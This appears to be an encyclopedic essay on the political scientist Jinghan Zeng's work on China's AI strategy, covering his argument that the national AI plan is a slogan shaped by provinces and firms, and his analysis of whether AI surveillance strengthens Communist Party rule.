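# Jinghan Zeng on China's AI strategy, securitization and authoritarian governance

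## Jinghan Zeng's career and the Chinese politics behind his work on AI

Jinghan Zeng is a political scientist who studies how politics inside China shapes the country's foreign policy and its use of artificial intelligence (AI). He argues that the national AI plan is closer to a slogan, which provinces, cities and firms interpret to suit their own purposes. He therefore disputes the common view that leaders in Beijing draw up a master plan and the rest of the country carries it out. He also argues that the Chinese Communist Party is gambling when it embraces AI. Most of this thinking predates his work on AI and comes from his studies of how the Party justifies its rule and how China makes foreign policy.

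### Career

Zeng comes from mainland China. He earned a master's degree at the University of Pittsburgh in 2011 and a doctorate at the University of Warwick, where he studied from May 2012 to April 2014, according to his author profile at The Conversation. Before his academic career, he worked in New York for the United Nations Department of Economic and Social Affairs. He taught at Warwick and De Montfort University, then became a senior lecturer at Royal Holloway, University of London.

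He then became professor of China and International Studies at Lancaster University, where he also directed the Confucius Institute, one of the centres for Chinese language and culture that Beijing sponsors at foreign universities. *Jinghan Zeng*, a speaker profile from Harvard's Davis Center, lists both titles. He has since written a memoir of his time as director.

City University of Hong Kong's *Academic & Teaching Staff* lists Zeng as professor and head of the Department of Public and International Affairs, with the geopolitics of AI among his interests. He and Tanya Filer of the University of Cambridge edit the Cambridge Forum on Technology and Global Affairs, an open-access journal from Cambridge University Press.

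### How the Party justifies its rule

In *The Chinese Communist Party's Capacity to Rule* (2015), Zeng argued that economic growth, the usual explanation, does not fully explain why the Party survived when the ruling parties of Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union fell. Growth had also created a problem, because the Party's constitution names communism as its ultimate goal, yet the Party had made the country richer by quasi-capitalist means. People could fairly ask what the Party was for. Zeng argued that it stayed in power partly by reworking its ideology and partly by learning to pass power from one set of leaders to the next without splitting.

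Zeng described leadership transitions as more stable and predictable than ever before, but later events have weakened that argument. China abolished the two-term limit on its presidency in 2018, and Xi Jinping took a third term as Party leader in 2022. Zeng carried his argument about ideology into his work on AI.

The 2015 book also contains his most systematic evidence. Zeng analysed 125 Chinese articles published between 2008 and 2012 with "legitimacy" (the grounds on which people accept the Party's rule) in the title. More than 40% of the authors thought the regime faced a legitimacy crisis or challenge, and only 1% rated its legitimacy as high. Opinion surveys gave a much more positive result. In the 2008 Asian Barometer, 74% of Chinese respondents agreed that their system of government, whatever its faults, was still the best for the country. Both findings can be right, since the public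 may be fairly content while the people who write for Party schools and policy journals worry about how long that will last. Such worry gives the Party a reason to look for new sources of legitimacy, and AI later became one of them.

Zeng's list of what supports the party's legitimacy has changed slightly. In 2015 he wrote that a capable party must promote growth, maintain social stability and defend China's national interests to stay legitimate. In *Artificial Intelligence and China's Authoritarian Governance*, Zeng (2020) named economic growth, social stability and ideology as the major sources of legitimacy, and asked how AI would affect each.

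### Fragmented authoritarianism, and the case of Jiangsu

Specialists on China have argued since the 1980s that its one-party state is much less unified than it looks. They describe a system of "fragmented authoritarianism", in which different levels of government and rival agencies each hold some power and bargain over policy. In *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, Zeng (2020) traces the modern form of this system to the market reforms that began in the late 1970s. The central government made local governments mainly responsible for growth in their own territory. Provinces and cities then competed for investment, skilled workers and favours from the centre, and their leaders gained both the means and a motive to ignore central economic orders.

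Jiangsu, a rich coastal province, is an example. In 2013 Xi announced what became the Belt and Road Initiative, a programme to build infrastructure and trade links with other countries. He gave few details, and the central government took a year and a half to issue guidelines. Zeng (2019), in *Narrating China's Belt and Road Initiative*, describes how the provinces spent that time paying for research and running newspaper campaigns to prove that the ancient Silk Road had started with them, because a place in a national project usually brings money and tax relief. Jiangsu had good reason to be confident because Xi had visited in December 2014 and called the province an "intersection point" of the initiative's land and sea routes.

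The guidelines came out on 28 March 2015 and mentioned neither Jiangsu nor any of its cities. Two hours earlier, the governor had been giving a speech on Jiangsu's contribution. The next day, local officials explained in a newspaper that other national documents still gave their port city of Lianyungang a leading role, and the provincial leadership quoted Xi to argue against the guidelines. Lianyungang then kept its existing plan with slight changes. Officials and scholars complained openly in the Chinese press, and Zeng found that their comments were still uncensored when he wrote.

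Zeng calls this an extreme case. Only four of China's 34 provincial-level units went unmentioned, and the other three reacted more quietly. The case can also be read as showing more central control than Zeng infers from it. The provinces spent eighteen months lobbying for a place in Beijing's document, and Jiangsu's best defence was a remark by the top leader. Beijing could not make Jiangsu drop its plans, but the provinces still wanted its approval.

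Local governments also shape national policy in this system. The city of Wuxi, for instance, devised policies to attract Chinese entrepreneurs back from overseas. Other cities copied and adapted them, and the central government eventually turned them into national talent policy. Beijing lets local governments experiment and take the blame for failures, then adopts what works. Zeng thinks the national AI plan came about in much the same way.

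### The Belt and Road Initiative and the uses of vagueness

With the political scientist Lee Jones, Zeng applied this view of the Chinese state to the whole Belt and Road Initiative. Jones and Zeng (2019), in *Understanding China's "Belt and Road Initiative"*, described it as a loose scheme that competing domestic interests, especially state-linked businesses, push along as they struggle for power and resources. Many foreign analysts saw it instead as a grand strategy to reshape the world order. Jones and Zeng expected its results to often differ from what China's leaders wanted, and thought they might even damage the country's foreign policy.

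In the same year, Cavanna (2019) came close to the opposite conclusion in *Unlocking the Gates of Eurasia*. He granted that the initiative had problems and ambiguities, but judged it much more coherent and resilient than many experts believed, with roots in Chinese grand strategy and the potential to erode American dominance. Some of this disagreement is over what "grand strategy" means. Jones and Zeng reserve the term for a long-term vision with a clear ranking of goals and the state's full resources behind it, and a programme open to every country and nearly every project fails that test. Cavanna gives more weight to what the initiative does for Chinese power. A badly coordinated programme can still add a lot to a country's power, so evidence of disorder in China's AI programme does not by itself show that the programme is weak.

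In *Slogan Politics* (2020), Zeng generalizes from this case to how Chinese leaders use slogans, covering three of Xi's foreign policy concepts, including the Belt and Road. He defines slogans as short, striking political phrases that focus attention and urge people to act. Leaders use them to declare intentions, spread propaganda and test loyalty, since officials show support for a leader by repeating his words. Leaders also use them to invite scholars and officials to work out what the phrases should mean. A province's enthusiasm for a slogan is therefore weak evidence of what the province will do.

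A policy slogan in this sense is a deliberately vague central goal, which local governments and firms interpret to suit themselves. Zeng gives two explanations for the vagueness. A broad phrase lets parties with different interests sign up to it, and the leader may have nothing more specific to offer because nobody has yet worked out the details. Only a leader who is vague on purpose has a strategy of sorts. Zeng finds both explanations at work in the Belt and Road and does not estimate how much each contributed.

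When Beijing leaves a political phrase vague, it loses control of what the phrase means. Chinese diplomats used "core interests" to tell foreigners which matters were not open to negotiation. Zeng reports that China's forestry sector then promoted its scheme for retiring farmland as a core interest too, hoping to get more resources. The Belt and Road grew from a policy for neighbouring countries in 2013 into one open to the whole world by 2015. Zeng acknowledged in the 2020 book that Beijing might later centralize the initiative and set clear priorities, but he saw no sign of this at the time.

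### The 2017 AI plan

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, completed the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July. Four central agencies had issued a three-year AI plan the year before, but the 2017 plan made AI a national strategy and drew worldwide attention. Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017) published an English version, *Full Translation*, within two weeks. The plan has three steps, each with a general aim and figures for the size of the industry.

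| By | General aim | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1,000 billion yuan |
| 2025 | Make major breakthroughs in theory and lead the world in some technologies | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5,000 billion yuan |
| 2030 | Become the world's primary centre of AI innovation | Over 1,000 billion yuan | Over 10,000 billion yuan |

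The targets for related industries in 2020 and the core industry in 2030 are both 1,000 billion yuan, so they are easy to confuse. The core targets imply growth of a little over 20% a year over the decade. They are national totals, and the passage that sets them does not assign a share to any province. Each step also includes a goal for rules, from the first ethical norms in 2020 to a fuller body of AI law by 2030.

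The text contains evidence for both sides of the argument over how China runs its AI policy. One of its basic principles is to use the socialist system's ability to "concentrate forces to do major undertakings", which fits the top-down view. Another is that the market should dominate, with companies choosing the technical route and the government limited to guidance, support and regulation. The drafters also conceded that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

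Growth and stability, two of Zeng's three sources of legitimacy, are prominent. The drafters called AI a "new engine of economic development" and wanted systems that could help maintain social stability by detecting changes in group psychology early. But they put international competition ahead of both. That order fits poorly with Zeng's view that the AI economy is the main goal and geopolitical advantage an extra, although the opening of a state document may be a poor guide to what motivates the officials who carry it out.

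Zeng interprets the plan the same way he interprets the Belt and Road. In *Can China become the AI superpower?* (Horton and Zeng, 2021), an interview for the London think tank Chatham House, he called it "primarily a way of mobilizing domestic actors". He also described provincial efforts before 2017 as minimal, which is hard to reconcile with his own argument that local governments led and Beijing followed.

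### The 2022 book and its evidence

Zeng's *Artificial Intelligence with Chinese Characteristics* (2022) brings these ideas together in 125 pages. Its main thesis, which few people would dispute, is that China's approach to AI is sophisticated and multifaceted and has brought the country considerable benefits and challenges. The three chapters between the introduction and the conclusion make more contentious claims. They cover, in turn, whether AI helps or endangers authoritarian rule, securitization (presenting AI as a security threat so that an audience accepts urgent measures), and whether China's AI policy comes from the top or from below.

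Each of the three chapters has a close counterpart among his articles, judging by the titles and dates in *Professor Jinghan Zeng*, Lancaster University's list of his publications. The governance article came out in *International Affairs* in November 2020, and the one on top-down command in *Global Policy* in May 2021. *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (Zeng, 2021) followed that October. Zeng had already written about two of these themes in 2016, when he asked in *International Affairs* whether big data would strengthen or threaten authoritarian rule, and published a study with Jonna Nyman of securitization in Chinese climate and energy politics.

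Zeng draws on fieldwork and Chinese documents, including government plans, official newspapers, industry reports and the writings of Chinese scholars. His interviews sometimes provide information that documents would not. A researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state think tank, told him that after the 2015 guidelines her institute could no longer openly discuss the wider implications of the Belt and Road. In the *Global Policy* article, he quotes an interviewee who thought national planning could help prevent disorderly competition over AI, but said that growth targets usually pushed local governments into it anyway.

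In the main text of that article, Zeng does not say how many people he interviewed or how he chose them, so readers cannot tell whether this interviewee's view was typical. His study of the 125 articles on legitimacy was easier to check because the book has a coding manual at the back. The documents have a different weakness, since local governments write their AI plans partly to please Beijing. Zeng himself says their enthusiastic responses are often a political performance. The plans are good evidence of what provinces promised and how they competed for attention, but much weaker evidence of what they built.

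## How China's national AI plan is made and carried out

Zeng argues in his *Global Policy* article that local governments and private firms were already developing AI for economic reasons, and that Beijing then endorsed their work. But when the 2017 AI plan came out, many foreign analysts took it as proof that Beijing was directing a single national effort. Zeng quotes a 2019 report for the US Congress, which noted that most analysts thought this unity gave China a distinct advantage over the United States. He also quotes the American futurist Amy Webb, who called China's AI push part of a coordinated attempt to build a new world order under Xi Jinping. He concludes that foreign analysts "vastly exaggerate" both Beijing's ability to coordinate the country and the progress of its AI.

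### From local experiments to a national slogan

Zeng's main evidence is a count of provincial AI plans, drawn from a Chinese industry report. Ten provincial governments issued 11 plans in 2015, and seven issued another nine in 2016. Some provinces issued plans in both years, so the 20 plans came from 14 provinces, all before the State Council published its own in July 2017. Guangdong, for example, released a plan for "intelligent manufacturing" in February 2016. Zeng traces the earliest provincial plans to 2009.

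Beijing then adopted AI as a national goal, defined broadly enough to include something relevant to every province. More than 15 provincial governments responded with AI policies. All 14 provinces that already had AI plans issued further ones after 2017, but many of these continued or slightly changed the old plans, which Zeng calls "old wine in a new bottle". Relabelling existing work as a response to Beijing's call looked like obedience from outside, and it allowed a province to seek central support for that work.

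Provinces then competed for the same scarce companies, engineers and investors by offering similar tax breaks, cheap rents and subsidies. One estimate put the shortage of qualified AI workers at over five million, and investment in the industry fell from about 148 billion yuan in 2018 to 97 billion in 2019. At least eight local governments held AI conferences in 2018 and competed to attract celebrity founders such as Alibaba's Jack Ma.

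Beijing was already promoting AI in 2015. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024), in *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China*, point to that year's Internet Plus Action Plan, the first long-term central plan to recognize AI as one of 11 emerging growth sectors. Other central policies of 2015 and 2016 promoted intelligent and autonomous systems, and Guangdong's manufacturing plan may have been a response to them. So the 20 plans show that provinces acted before the State Council issued its AI plan, but not that they acted before Beijing took an interest. This objection does not apply to the plans from 2009 onwards, but only a broad definition of AI would cover them all.

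The order of events does not show that Beijing copied the provinces, either. Zeng traces national talent policy back to Wuxi, but he names no local AI scheme that the drafters of the national plan adopted. He also reports a different explanation, that the Ministry of Science and Technology used the plan to gain power over its rivals. The plan placed an implementation office inside the ministry, which gave the ministry influence over research that other ministries and scientists at the national academies had steered.

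Zeng argues that the central government is also divided. The science ministry, the industry ministry, the planning commission and the internet regulator all competed for control of AI policy. If one of them pushed the national AI plan through for its own ends, the plan came from a struggle inside the central government as well as from local experiments.

*Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) gives clearer examples of local projects gaining national backing. The online retailer JD.com signed a cooperation agreement with Shaanxi province in 2015 and got permission to test delivery drones throughout the province in 2017. A year later, the national aviation regulator chose the company to lead an official pilot scheme there. Guizhou, a poor inland province, began developing cloud computing in 2011, and by 2021 Beijing had made it a major hub in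 a national scheme to process data in the west of the country.

### Provincial targets and "fake AI"

Zeng added up 11 provinces' targets for the core AI industry and got 344 billion yuan, against a national target of 150 billion for 2020. Shanghai's target of 100 billion and Sichuan's of 50 billion would together have met the national one. Hunan's target was for 2021 and Zhejiang's for 2022. Without those two, the total is 284 billion, which is still almost double the national target even though it leaves out most provinces.

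A widely cited Chinese report put the industry's actual size at 57 billion yuan in 2019, about a sixth of what the 11 provinces had promised. Estimates for 2020 ranged from 40 to 160 billion yuan, as experts disagreed about what to count.

Khanal and colleagues also added up the provinces' targets and got 432 billion yuan for 2020. Where a province had set a target only for 2022 or later, they estimated its 2020 figure from growth rates, which is how they got 112 billion for the city of Beijing, compared with Zeng's 50 billion. For 2025, they found that eight provinces had set targets totalling 704 billion yuan, against a national target of 400 billion. The provincial total fell from nearly three times the national target to less than twice, but fewer provinces had set a target for 2025.

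If Beijing had divided the national target among the provinces, the provincial targets would have added up to a total much closer to it. The gap supports Zeng's view that coordination was poor. Still, provinces probably promised too much partly because they cared what Beijing thought. Otherwise, they would have had less reason to outbid their neighbours.

An AI expert whom Zeng interviewed in March 2020 thought the figures were not very important because, "unlike poverty alleviation tasks, there is no pass line". This remark, which Zeng quotes in an endnote, matters to his argument because it implies that Beijing can set a firm standard when it wants to and had not done so for AI.

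The subsidies also attracted firms that had little to do with AI. Zeng cites a 2018 report by the consultancy Deloitte, according to which "90% or even 99%" of China's AI companies were fake and used the label to obtain state money. A Shanghai researcher and an investor each told the Chinese press that 90% of AI products were not real AI. Some firms probably did cheat, but these estimates are very weak evidence of how many. Zeng gives no sample for any of them and no test for telling real AI from fake, and two of the three concern products rather than companies. He also argues that AI is very hard to define, which makes the share of fakes just as hard to measure.

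### Whether Beijing can steer the provinces

Zeng infers from all this that Beijing has limited capacity to direct the country towards one goal. Yet when he explains why it does not intervene more, he mostly describes a choice. China's leaders want economic growth above all, and they learned under Mao Zedong that central planning does not deliver it. Only the feuding among central agencies suggests that Beijing would fail if it tried to intervene more. If Beijing leaves the provinces alone because competition between them has worked well, it can change its mind when competition stops working.

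A reviewer of Zeng's 2022 book, which repeats the argument, found it convincing but thought he came too close to treating policymaking as either top-down or bottom-up. Large Chinese policies often develop over time as the centre issues calls and localities respond. AI became a top priority only in the second half of the 2010s, so Zeng was describing an early stage. The reviewer already saw digital policy becoming more centralized and questioned how well the argument would last.

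In *China's AI Development Trajectory*, Adam Bartley (2025), a security researcher at RMIT University in Australia, argues that China has already shifted towards central coordination, starting in 2022. He thinks decentralization worked as long as China could easily get what it needed from abroad, and that American export controls ended that easy access. He calls the result a hybrid in which provinces and firms keep their freedom where growth is the main concern, while the Party takes control of technologies it considers strategic. Since he counts AI among those technologies, it is unclear how much freedom he thinks the provinces still have over AI.

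Bartley's evidence for the shift is thin. He relies largely on two ministry documents that promise better coordination, and one of them dates from 2021, before the shift he describes. Such promises deserve as much suspicion as the provinces' promises of growth. His own example of computer chips shows that central attention does not guarantee success either. Beijing wanted China to meet 70% of its own chip needs by 2025, but it met an estimated 30% in 2024.

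Khanal and colleagues offer better evidence on whether provinces share Beijing's aims. They collected 580 provincial policy documents from 2017 to 2022 and compared the provincial AI plans with the national one. The national plan uses terms for international competition and competitiveness 14 times and "national security" eight times. All the provincial plans combined use the competition terms 11 times and "national security" four times. Anhui's planners worried about competition from other Chinese provinces rather than from abroad. "Defence" appears more often, mainly because provinces such as Shaanxi and Sichuan have large military industries to promote.

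Word counts like these cannot settle the question, because defence and foreign policy are the central government's job and provincial officials might leave them out even when they were doing what Beijing wanted. The difference over research is better evidence, since the drafters of the national plan wanted breakthroughs in basic theory, while provincial officials wrote mostly about applications and companies.

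Provinces were also slow to issue long-term AI plans. By May 2023, seven of the 31 still had none, and the city of Beijing, China's leading centre for AI, had only just issued its own. Khanal and colleagues found that provinces with more money, stronger firms and better universities tended to take longer. They suggest that weaker provinces copy central policy quickly, while stronger ones adapt it to their own needs. How quickly a province responds to central policy may therefore be a poor guide to how much AI it goes on to develop.

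### Private firms and DeepSeek

Zeng gives private firms much of the credit for China's progress in AI. In the article, he argues that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu drove AI forward in search of profit, without instructions from Beijing. But in his Chatham House interview with Horton earlier the same year, he said that companies such as Alibaba and Baidu have to work very closely with the government and face serious consequences if they do not.

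Cheng and Lim help reconcile these two accounts. They studied 15 companies that the science ministry named "AI National Champions" between 2017 and 2019. The ministry assigned each a field, such as driverless cars for Baidu and medical imaging for Tencent. On average, the state owned just 6.17% of these companies. Cheng and Lim write that the state held shares in only three of them, but their table lists five. The largest stake was 41.6%, in the surveillance company Hikvision.

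The state also influences firms through shareholdings. Some state investors nominate directors, and others hold "golden shares", often about 1% of a company, that carry a veto over major decisions. Firms influence the state too. In 2022, Baidu's head, Robin Li, used his seat on a national advisory body to lobby for rules that would help driverless cars. The same year, Wuhan let Baidu run driverless taxis before China had a national law on liability for their accidents.

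Local governments steer firms mainly with money. Shenzhen, for instance, sets aside up to 500 million yuan a year for developing and training AI models. The Party judges local officials partly on growth, technological upgrading and how well they serve national priorities. Officials who subsidize AI companies can therefore help their cities, Beijing and their own careers.

This is a serious challenge to Zeng, who treats local self-interest as evidence against central control. If Beijing sets the rewards, it may be using that self-interest to achieve its goals. However, Cheng and Lim do not measure how often this works, and a firm that takes a subsidy may only be doing what it had already planned.

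DeepSeek's history supports Zeng's emphasis on entrepreneurs. The company shook American stock markets in January 2025 with AI models that rivalled leading American ones. According to Ma's *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek* (2025), its founder, Liang Wenfeng, ran a hedge fund, High-Flyer, that used AI to predict market trends. He began buying thousands of Nvidia chips in 2021 and started DeepSeek in 2023 with High-Flyer's money. Caixin Global's *How China's Quant Funds Became AI Incubators* (2025) describes how funds like his backed risky AI projects that other Chinese investors avoided.

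High-Flyer, a private hedge fund, supplied DeepSeek's money and chips, but the state had some involvement. Both companies had government recognition and were close to leading national research institutions, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Predicting the Next 'DeepSeek Event'*, which treats the importance of official backing as debatable. Liang also met Premier Li Qiang in January 2025.

DeepSeek also counts against Zeng's claim that foreigners exaggerated China's progress. In the 2021 interview, he said that China lacked genuine innovations in AI, especially ones the market valued, and suggested that the state's approach might be partly to blame. DeepSeek produced such an innovation four years later, despite poor coordination and wasted subsidies.

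### Xi's criticism and the new five-year plan

In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, a body of about two dozen senior Party leaders, that China must plan its computing infrastructure as a whole. He also wanted to use tax policy and government purchasing to support AI, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Provincial leaders reacted much as they had in 2017. Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* describes special meetings that officials in Zhejiang, Jilin and Shandong called to carry out Xi's instructions. Zhejiang's Party secretary pledged to build more computing power and speed up the use of AI across the economy.

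By July Xi was complaining that provinces all wanted the same industries. At a conference on urban policy in Beijing, he said that new projects always involved AI, computing power or new-energy vehicles. "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" he asked. Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025) quotes this from the front page of the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper. The Party journal *Qiushi* printed a text of the speech in January 2026. In the English version from Sinocism's *Qiushi 《求是》 2026/02* (2026), Xi tells cities to build on their own resources and "avoid homogeneous competition".

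Bartley treats Xi's criticism as part of a clampdown on local autonomy. It supports Zeng's argument at least as well, because eight years after the national plan the provinces were still duplicating one another's projects. Yet the provinces had invested in response to a call from the central government, according to analysts cited by Chinascope, a digest of the Chinese-language press. Beijing seems able to get the provinces to pursue the same goal, but much less able to make them divide up the work.

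Beijing kept its ambitions high after Xi's complaint. In March 2026 the government promised to expand "AI Plus", its programme for using AI throughout the economy, and to encourage large-scale commercial use in key sectors, as Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) reported. A week later the national legislature passed the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets policy for 2026 to 2030. It includes a pledge of "extraordinary measures" to help China lead in AI and other advanced technologies, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026).

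Xi headed the group that drafted the Party's proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan, and local officials took part, as he explained in a speech reprinted in *理论学习参考* (2026), a study pack from Fujian province's drug regulator. The finished plan allows for both central control and local choice. EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, insists on the Party's "centralized, unified leadership" but also calls for new industries to develop "in line with local conditions".

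Some measures in the 15th Five-Year Plan could restrain the competition that Zeng described. The drafters want a unified national market, which would make it harder for provinces to favour their own companies. Digital Policy Alert's *State Council published outline of 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) also lists provisions on pricing and industry self-discipline. Like the 2017 plan, this one is a statement of intent. Whether provinces give up AI projects that duplicate their neighbours' will be a better test of Beijing's control.

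## Whether AI strengthens Communist Party rule

In the early 2010s, many scholars expected the internet to weaken dictatorships. Protesters in the Arab Spring had organized on Facebook and YouTube, and some writers hoped for a new wave of democracy. When those hopes faded, other scholars argued that governments could use the same technology to censor, watch and persuade their citizens. Zeng took up the question in two articles, on big data in 2016 and on AI in 2020. In both, he accepts that the Chinese state has made good use of digital technology but doubts that this makes the Party safe.

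### Data and power inside the state

In *China's date with big data* (2016), Zeng describes China as moving towards a "Big Brother 2.0" model. The state combines coercion with co-optation, or winning people's cooperation by offering them something. In *The big data bureau*, Lin and Wang describe how Chinese cities did both during the pandemic by adjusting their social credit systems, which score people's behaviour. Medical workers could earn 30 to 50 points by volunteering to go to Hubei, the province where the outbreak began, while people who "spread rumours" online lost points. Anyone whose score fell too low went on a blacklist.

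Zeng's second argument is more original because it concerns how technology shifts power within the state, whereas most scholars had asked whether technology gives more power to the state or to society. Zeng argued that massive collections of data could backfire on the regime by changing who holds power inside it. An agency that keeps files on everyone also has files on officials, including its own superiors. AsiaNews (2022) reported the arrest of an executive at WeChat, China's main messaging app, for sharing users' data with a deputy police minister. If the report is right, a senior official had found a private source of information that he could use against rivals.

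Companies may also gain power. In his review of *Artificial Intelligence with Chinese Characteristics*, Creemers points out that private firms hold the vast majority of the data on Chinese citizens that AI could use. Central authorities have struggled to obtain this data. Creemers thinks Zeng should have paid more attention to this.

Data could also strengthen the central government. In an earlier paper, *Disrupting the Chinese state*, Creemers argued that new ways of gathering and processing data improve the state's ability to govern. Beijing has often known surprisingly little about the country. Ren (2023), in *The Double-edged Sword of Digital Governance in China*, notes that the 2010 census found 13 million people without household registration, which Chinese citizens need to attend school, marry or buy property. With accurate, up-to-date figures, the central government could check what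 local officials tell it.

Data may move power towards Beijing or away from it, and only a shift away would threaten the leadership. Zeng raised this only as a possibility. One reported arrest shows that the danger is real, but also that the leadership noticed and acted.

### Public services and surveillance

In the 2020 article, Zeng describes how the state uses AI both to serve people and to control them. Guangzhou introduced an "AI + Robot" system for registering businesses in 2017. It checks applicants' faces and electronic signatures, and according to Xinhua, the state news agency, it cut the process from three days to ten minutes. Zhejiang province has worked with Alibaba since 2018 to improve how it answers questions and complaints. Police use software to look for abducted children by predicting how a child's face has changed with age and comparing the result with a database of missing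 people.

The official *Technology Daily* reported that that software makes 100,000 comparisons a second with 99.9% accuracy. Even if this is right, about 100 of every 100,000 comparisons would be wrong, so officers would still have to check the results. There is also reason to be careful with all such figures because, as Zeng points out, the 2017 AI plan calls for the media to publicize AI achievements quickly and build public support for AI.

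The police use similar technology to try to predict who will commit crimes. Zeng cites a 2017 news report on a system, then in development, that would track people's movements, including visits to hardware stores that sell kitchen knives, and alert officers to anyone suspicious. A vice-minister of science said that smart systems could show in advance "who might be a terrorist, who might do something bad". Zeng compares this to the film *Minority Report*, but he offers no evidence that the predictions were accurate.

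During the pandemic, Tencent and Alibaba built a health code app that tracked people's movements and gave each user a green, yellow or red code. Only people with a green code could enter offices, public transport and residential areas. Nearly a billion people used the app, which helped to control infection and also shared its data with the police.

Better public services may themselves build support for the Party. Ren writes that Chinese people in the 1990s had to visit several offices to get one document, and could lose their place in the process over a single mistake. By 2017, 94% of counties had a public service centre. Hangzhou's residents can now book hospital appointments and handle property registration through WeChat. Satisfaction with the government rose as services spread, although Ren also thinks that officials came to treat governing as a technical task and neglected dialogue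 with citizens. Zeng opens with public services but then judges AI's effect on the Party only by growth, stability and ideology, so he may underrate how much AI helps the Party by improving services.

### The problem of incompatible cameras

Zeng's best evidence that surveillance has limits concerns street cameras. He reports that eight of the world's ten most heavily watched cities in 2019 were in China, and that China had one public camera for every 4.1 people in 2018. The second figure is less striking than it looks, because the headline of the news article he cites for it gives about the same ratio for the United States. What a government can do with the recordings matters more than the number of cameras.

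China's surveillance network, the world's largest, could do less than many people assumed. Government departments, public institutions and other organizations had each installed their own cameras, and one street might have dozens with different owners. The cameras often used different video standards and information systems, which made it hard to combine or share the recordings, and many owners did not want to share them anyway. Zeng sees this example of fragmented authoritarianism as an ironic restraint on the network.

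Zeng thinks AI could remove this restraint. Some cities ran trials that joined thousands of cameras into one network. "City brains" go further by combining many streams of data about a city. The German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP) warns that the authorities may use them to stop protests before they start.

Even when software can convert between video formats, departments may still refuse to share their recordings. By October 2018, 79 cities had set up "big data bureaus" to tackle this problem. Lin and Wang, who interviewed 14 officials in four cities in 2020 and 2021, report that every department must upload its data to the bureau's central platform. A department that needs other agencies' data for a particular task asks the bureau for it, with the mayor's approval, and must upload any new data it collects. Previously, the environmental bureau might fine a company while the market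 regulator, unaware of the fine, rated it excellent.

Lin and Wang conclude that the bureaus solved the problem "to a certain extent", which may be generous because their interviewees worked for the system. *The China dream goes digital*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, reports that some Chinese experts still complained that government data was poorly connected. Where sharing did improve, it was in large part because mayors ordered it. Zeng gives AI too much credit for what was partly an ordinary administrative reform. The reform also gave mayors control over who sees the data, the kind of shift inside the state that Zeng had predicted in 2016.

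People remain important to surveillance too. In *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, Deng, Demes and Chen describe a system that merges digital technology with grassroots organizations. This makes it difficult to say how much of the state's control comes from AI.

### Whether Chinese people care about privacy

Zeng gives several reasons why China could adopt AI surveillance faster than Western democracies. China has a large security budget and no strong legislature to question it. Its technology companies are in no position to refuse the police the way Apple refused the FBI in 2016. He also thinks Chinese society has "weak civil awareness", meaning people are less conscious of their rights. He saw the main obstacles in China as technical, whereas San Francisco and Boston had banned their police from using facial recognition.

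The claim about awareness is the weakest of these. Zeng's 2023 article *Shaping AI's Future?* cites a survey on facial recognition that a research group at the newspaper *Southern Metropolis Daily* published in December 2019, nine months before Zeng finished the manuscript of his 2020 article. According to the 2023 article, nearly 80% of respondents worried about data leaks, although the headline of the newspaper report gives the figure as "over 70 percent". More than 70% wanted a special body to regulate facial recognition.

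Zeng has a partial answer. He acknowledged in 2020 that Chinese people discuss privacy, but said they mostly complain about companies. Someone who fears a leak from a shopping app may be happy for the police to have the same data.

But police data has leaked as well, including information on a billion people from the Shanghai police in 2022, according to Washington Examiner's *The cracks in China's Big Brother armor*. AsiaNews reported that the records went back to 1995 and included people whom the police had summoned for discussing politics. Security analysts said the data had sat unencrypted on Alibaba's cloud service for over a year. *How Hacktivists in China Are Using Data Leaks for Dissent* describes how censors quickly remove public comments after leaks like this. People who cannot discuss a leak will find it very hard to organize against the agency responsible, so censorship explains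 the lack of open resistance at least as well as indifference does.

China has also passed privacy laws since Zeng wrote, including the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, which set strict rules on how organizations collect and use personal data. However, Zeng notes in a 2023 article that Chinese rules mainly restrict companies and other users outside the state, while European rules bind governments too. China's Cyber Security Law gives the state access to data that affects national security, the economy or the public interest, which could cover almost anything. Lv and Luo, in *Asymmetrical Power Between Internet Giants and Users in China*, argue that the government and the big internet companies both want to exploit people's data, and that regulation hinders both. Rules that bind only companies suit the Party because its leaders can present themselves as protectors of people's privacy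 without giving up their own access.

### Data and computing power

Zeng also argued in 2020 that China's huge population gave it an advantage in data. He relied on Kai-Fu Lee, a Chinese technology investor, who had written that once a country has enough computing power and engineers, the amount of data determines how well its algorithms work. China had 854 million internet users in 2019, compared with 312 million in the United States.

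This argument was reasonable for facial recognition, which improves with more pictures of faces. It is weaker for large language models, which learn from text written all over the world and need enormous computing power. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the advanced chips used to train such models and the equipment used to make those chips.

It has therefore become harder for China to obtain "enough" computing power, which Lee took almost for granted. The shortage probably matters more for the economy than for surveillance, because recognizing faces takes far less computing power than training a leading language model. Creemers's point about private firms further weakens the argument, because the state can make only limited use of data it struggles to obtain.

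### Whether surveillance prevents unrest

Zeng's main claim in the 2020 article is that surveillance cannot guarantee the Party's survival, however powerful it becomes. The outcome depends on how AI affects the Party's legitimacy.

The best-known statistical study of the question, *AI-tocracy* (2023), presents surveillance as more effective. The economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined records of unrest across China with government contracts for facial-recognition AI. They found that local governments bought more of the technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. The companies that won the contracts then innovated more, for both commercial and government customers, and became more likely to export.

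These results fit Zeng's view that AI strengthens the security services. They fit less well with his treatment of surveillance and growth as largely separate. If police contracts help companies develop products they can sell elsewhere, the state's spending on control also supports the AI economy. But the study measures local unrest and company output, not whether people accept the Party's right to rule.

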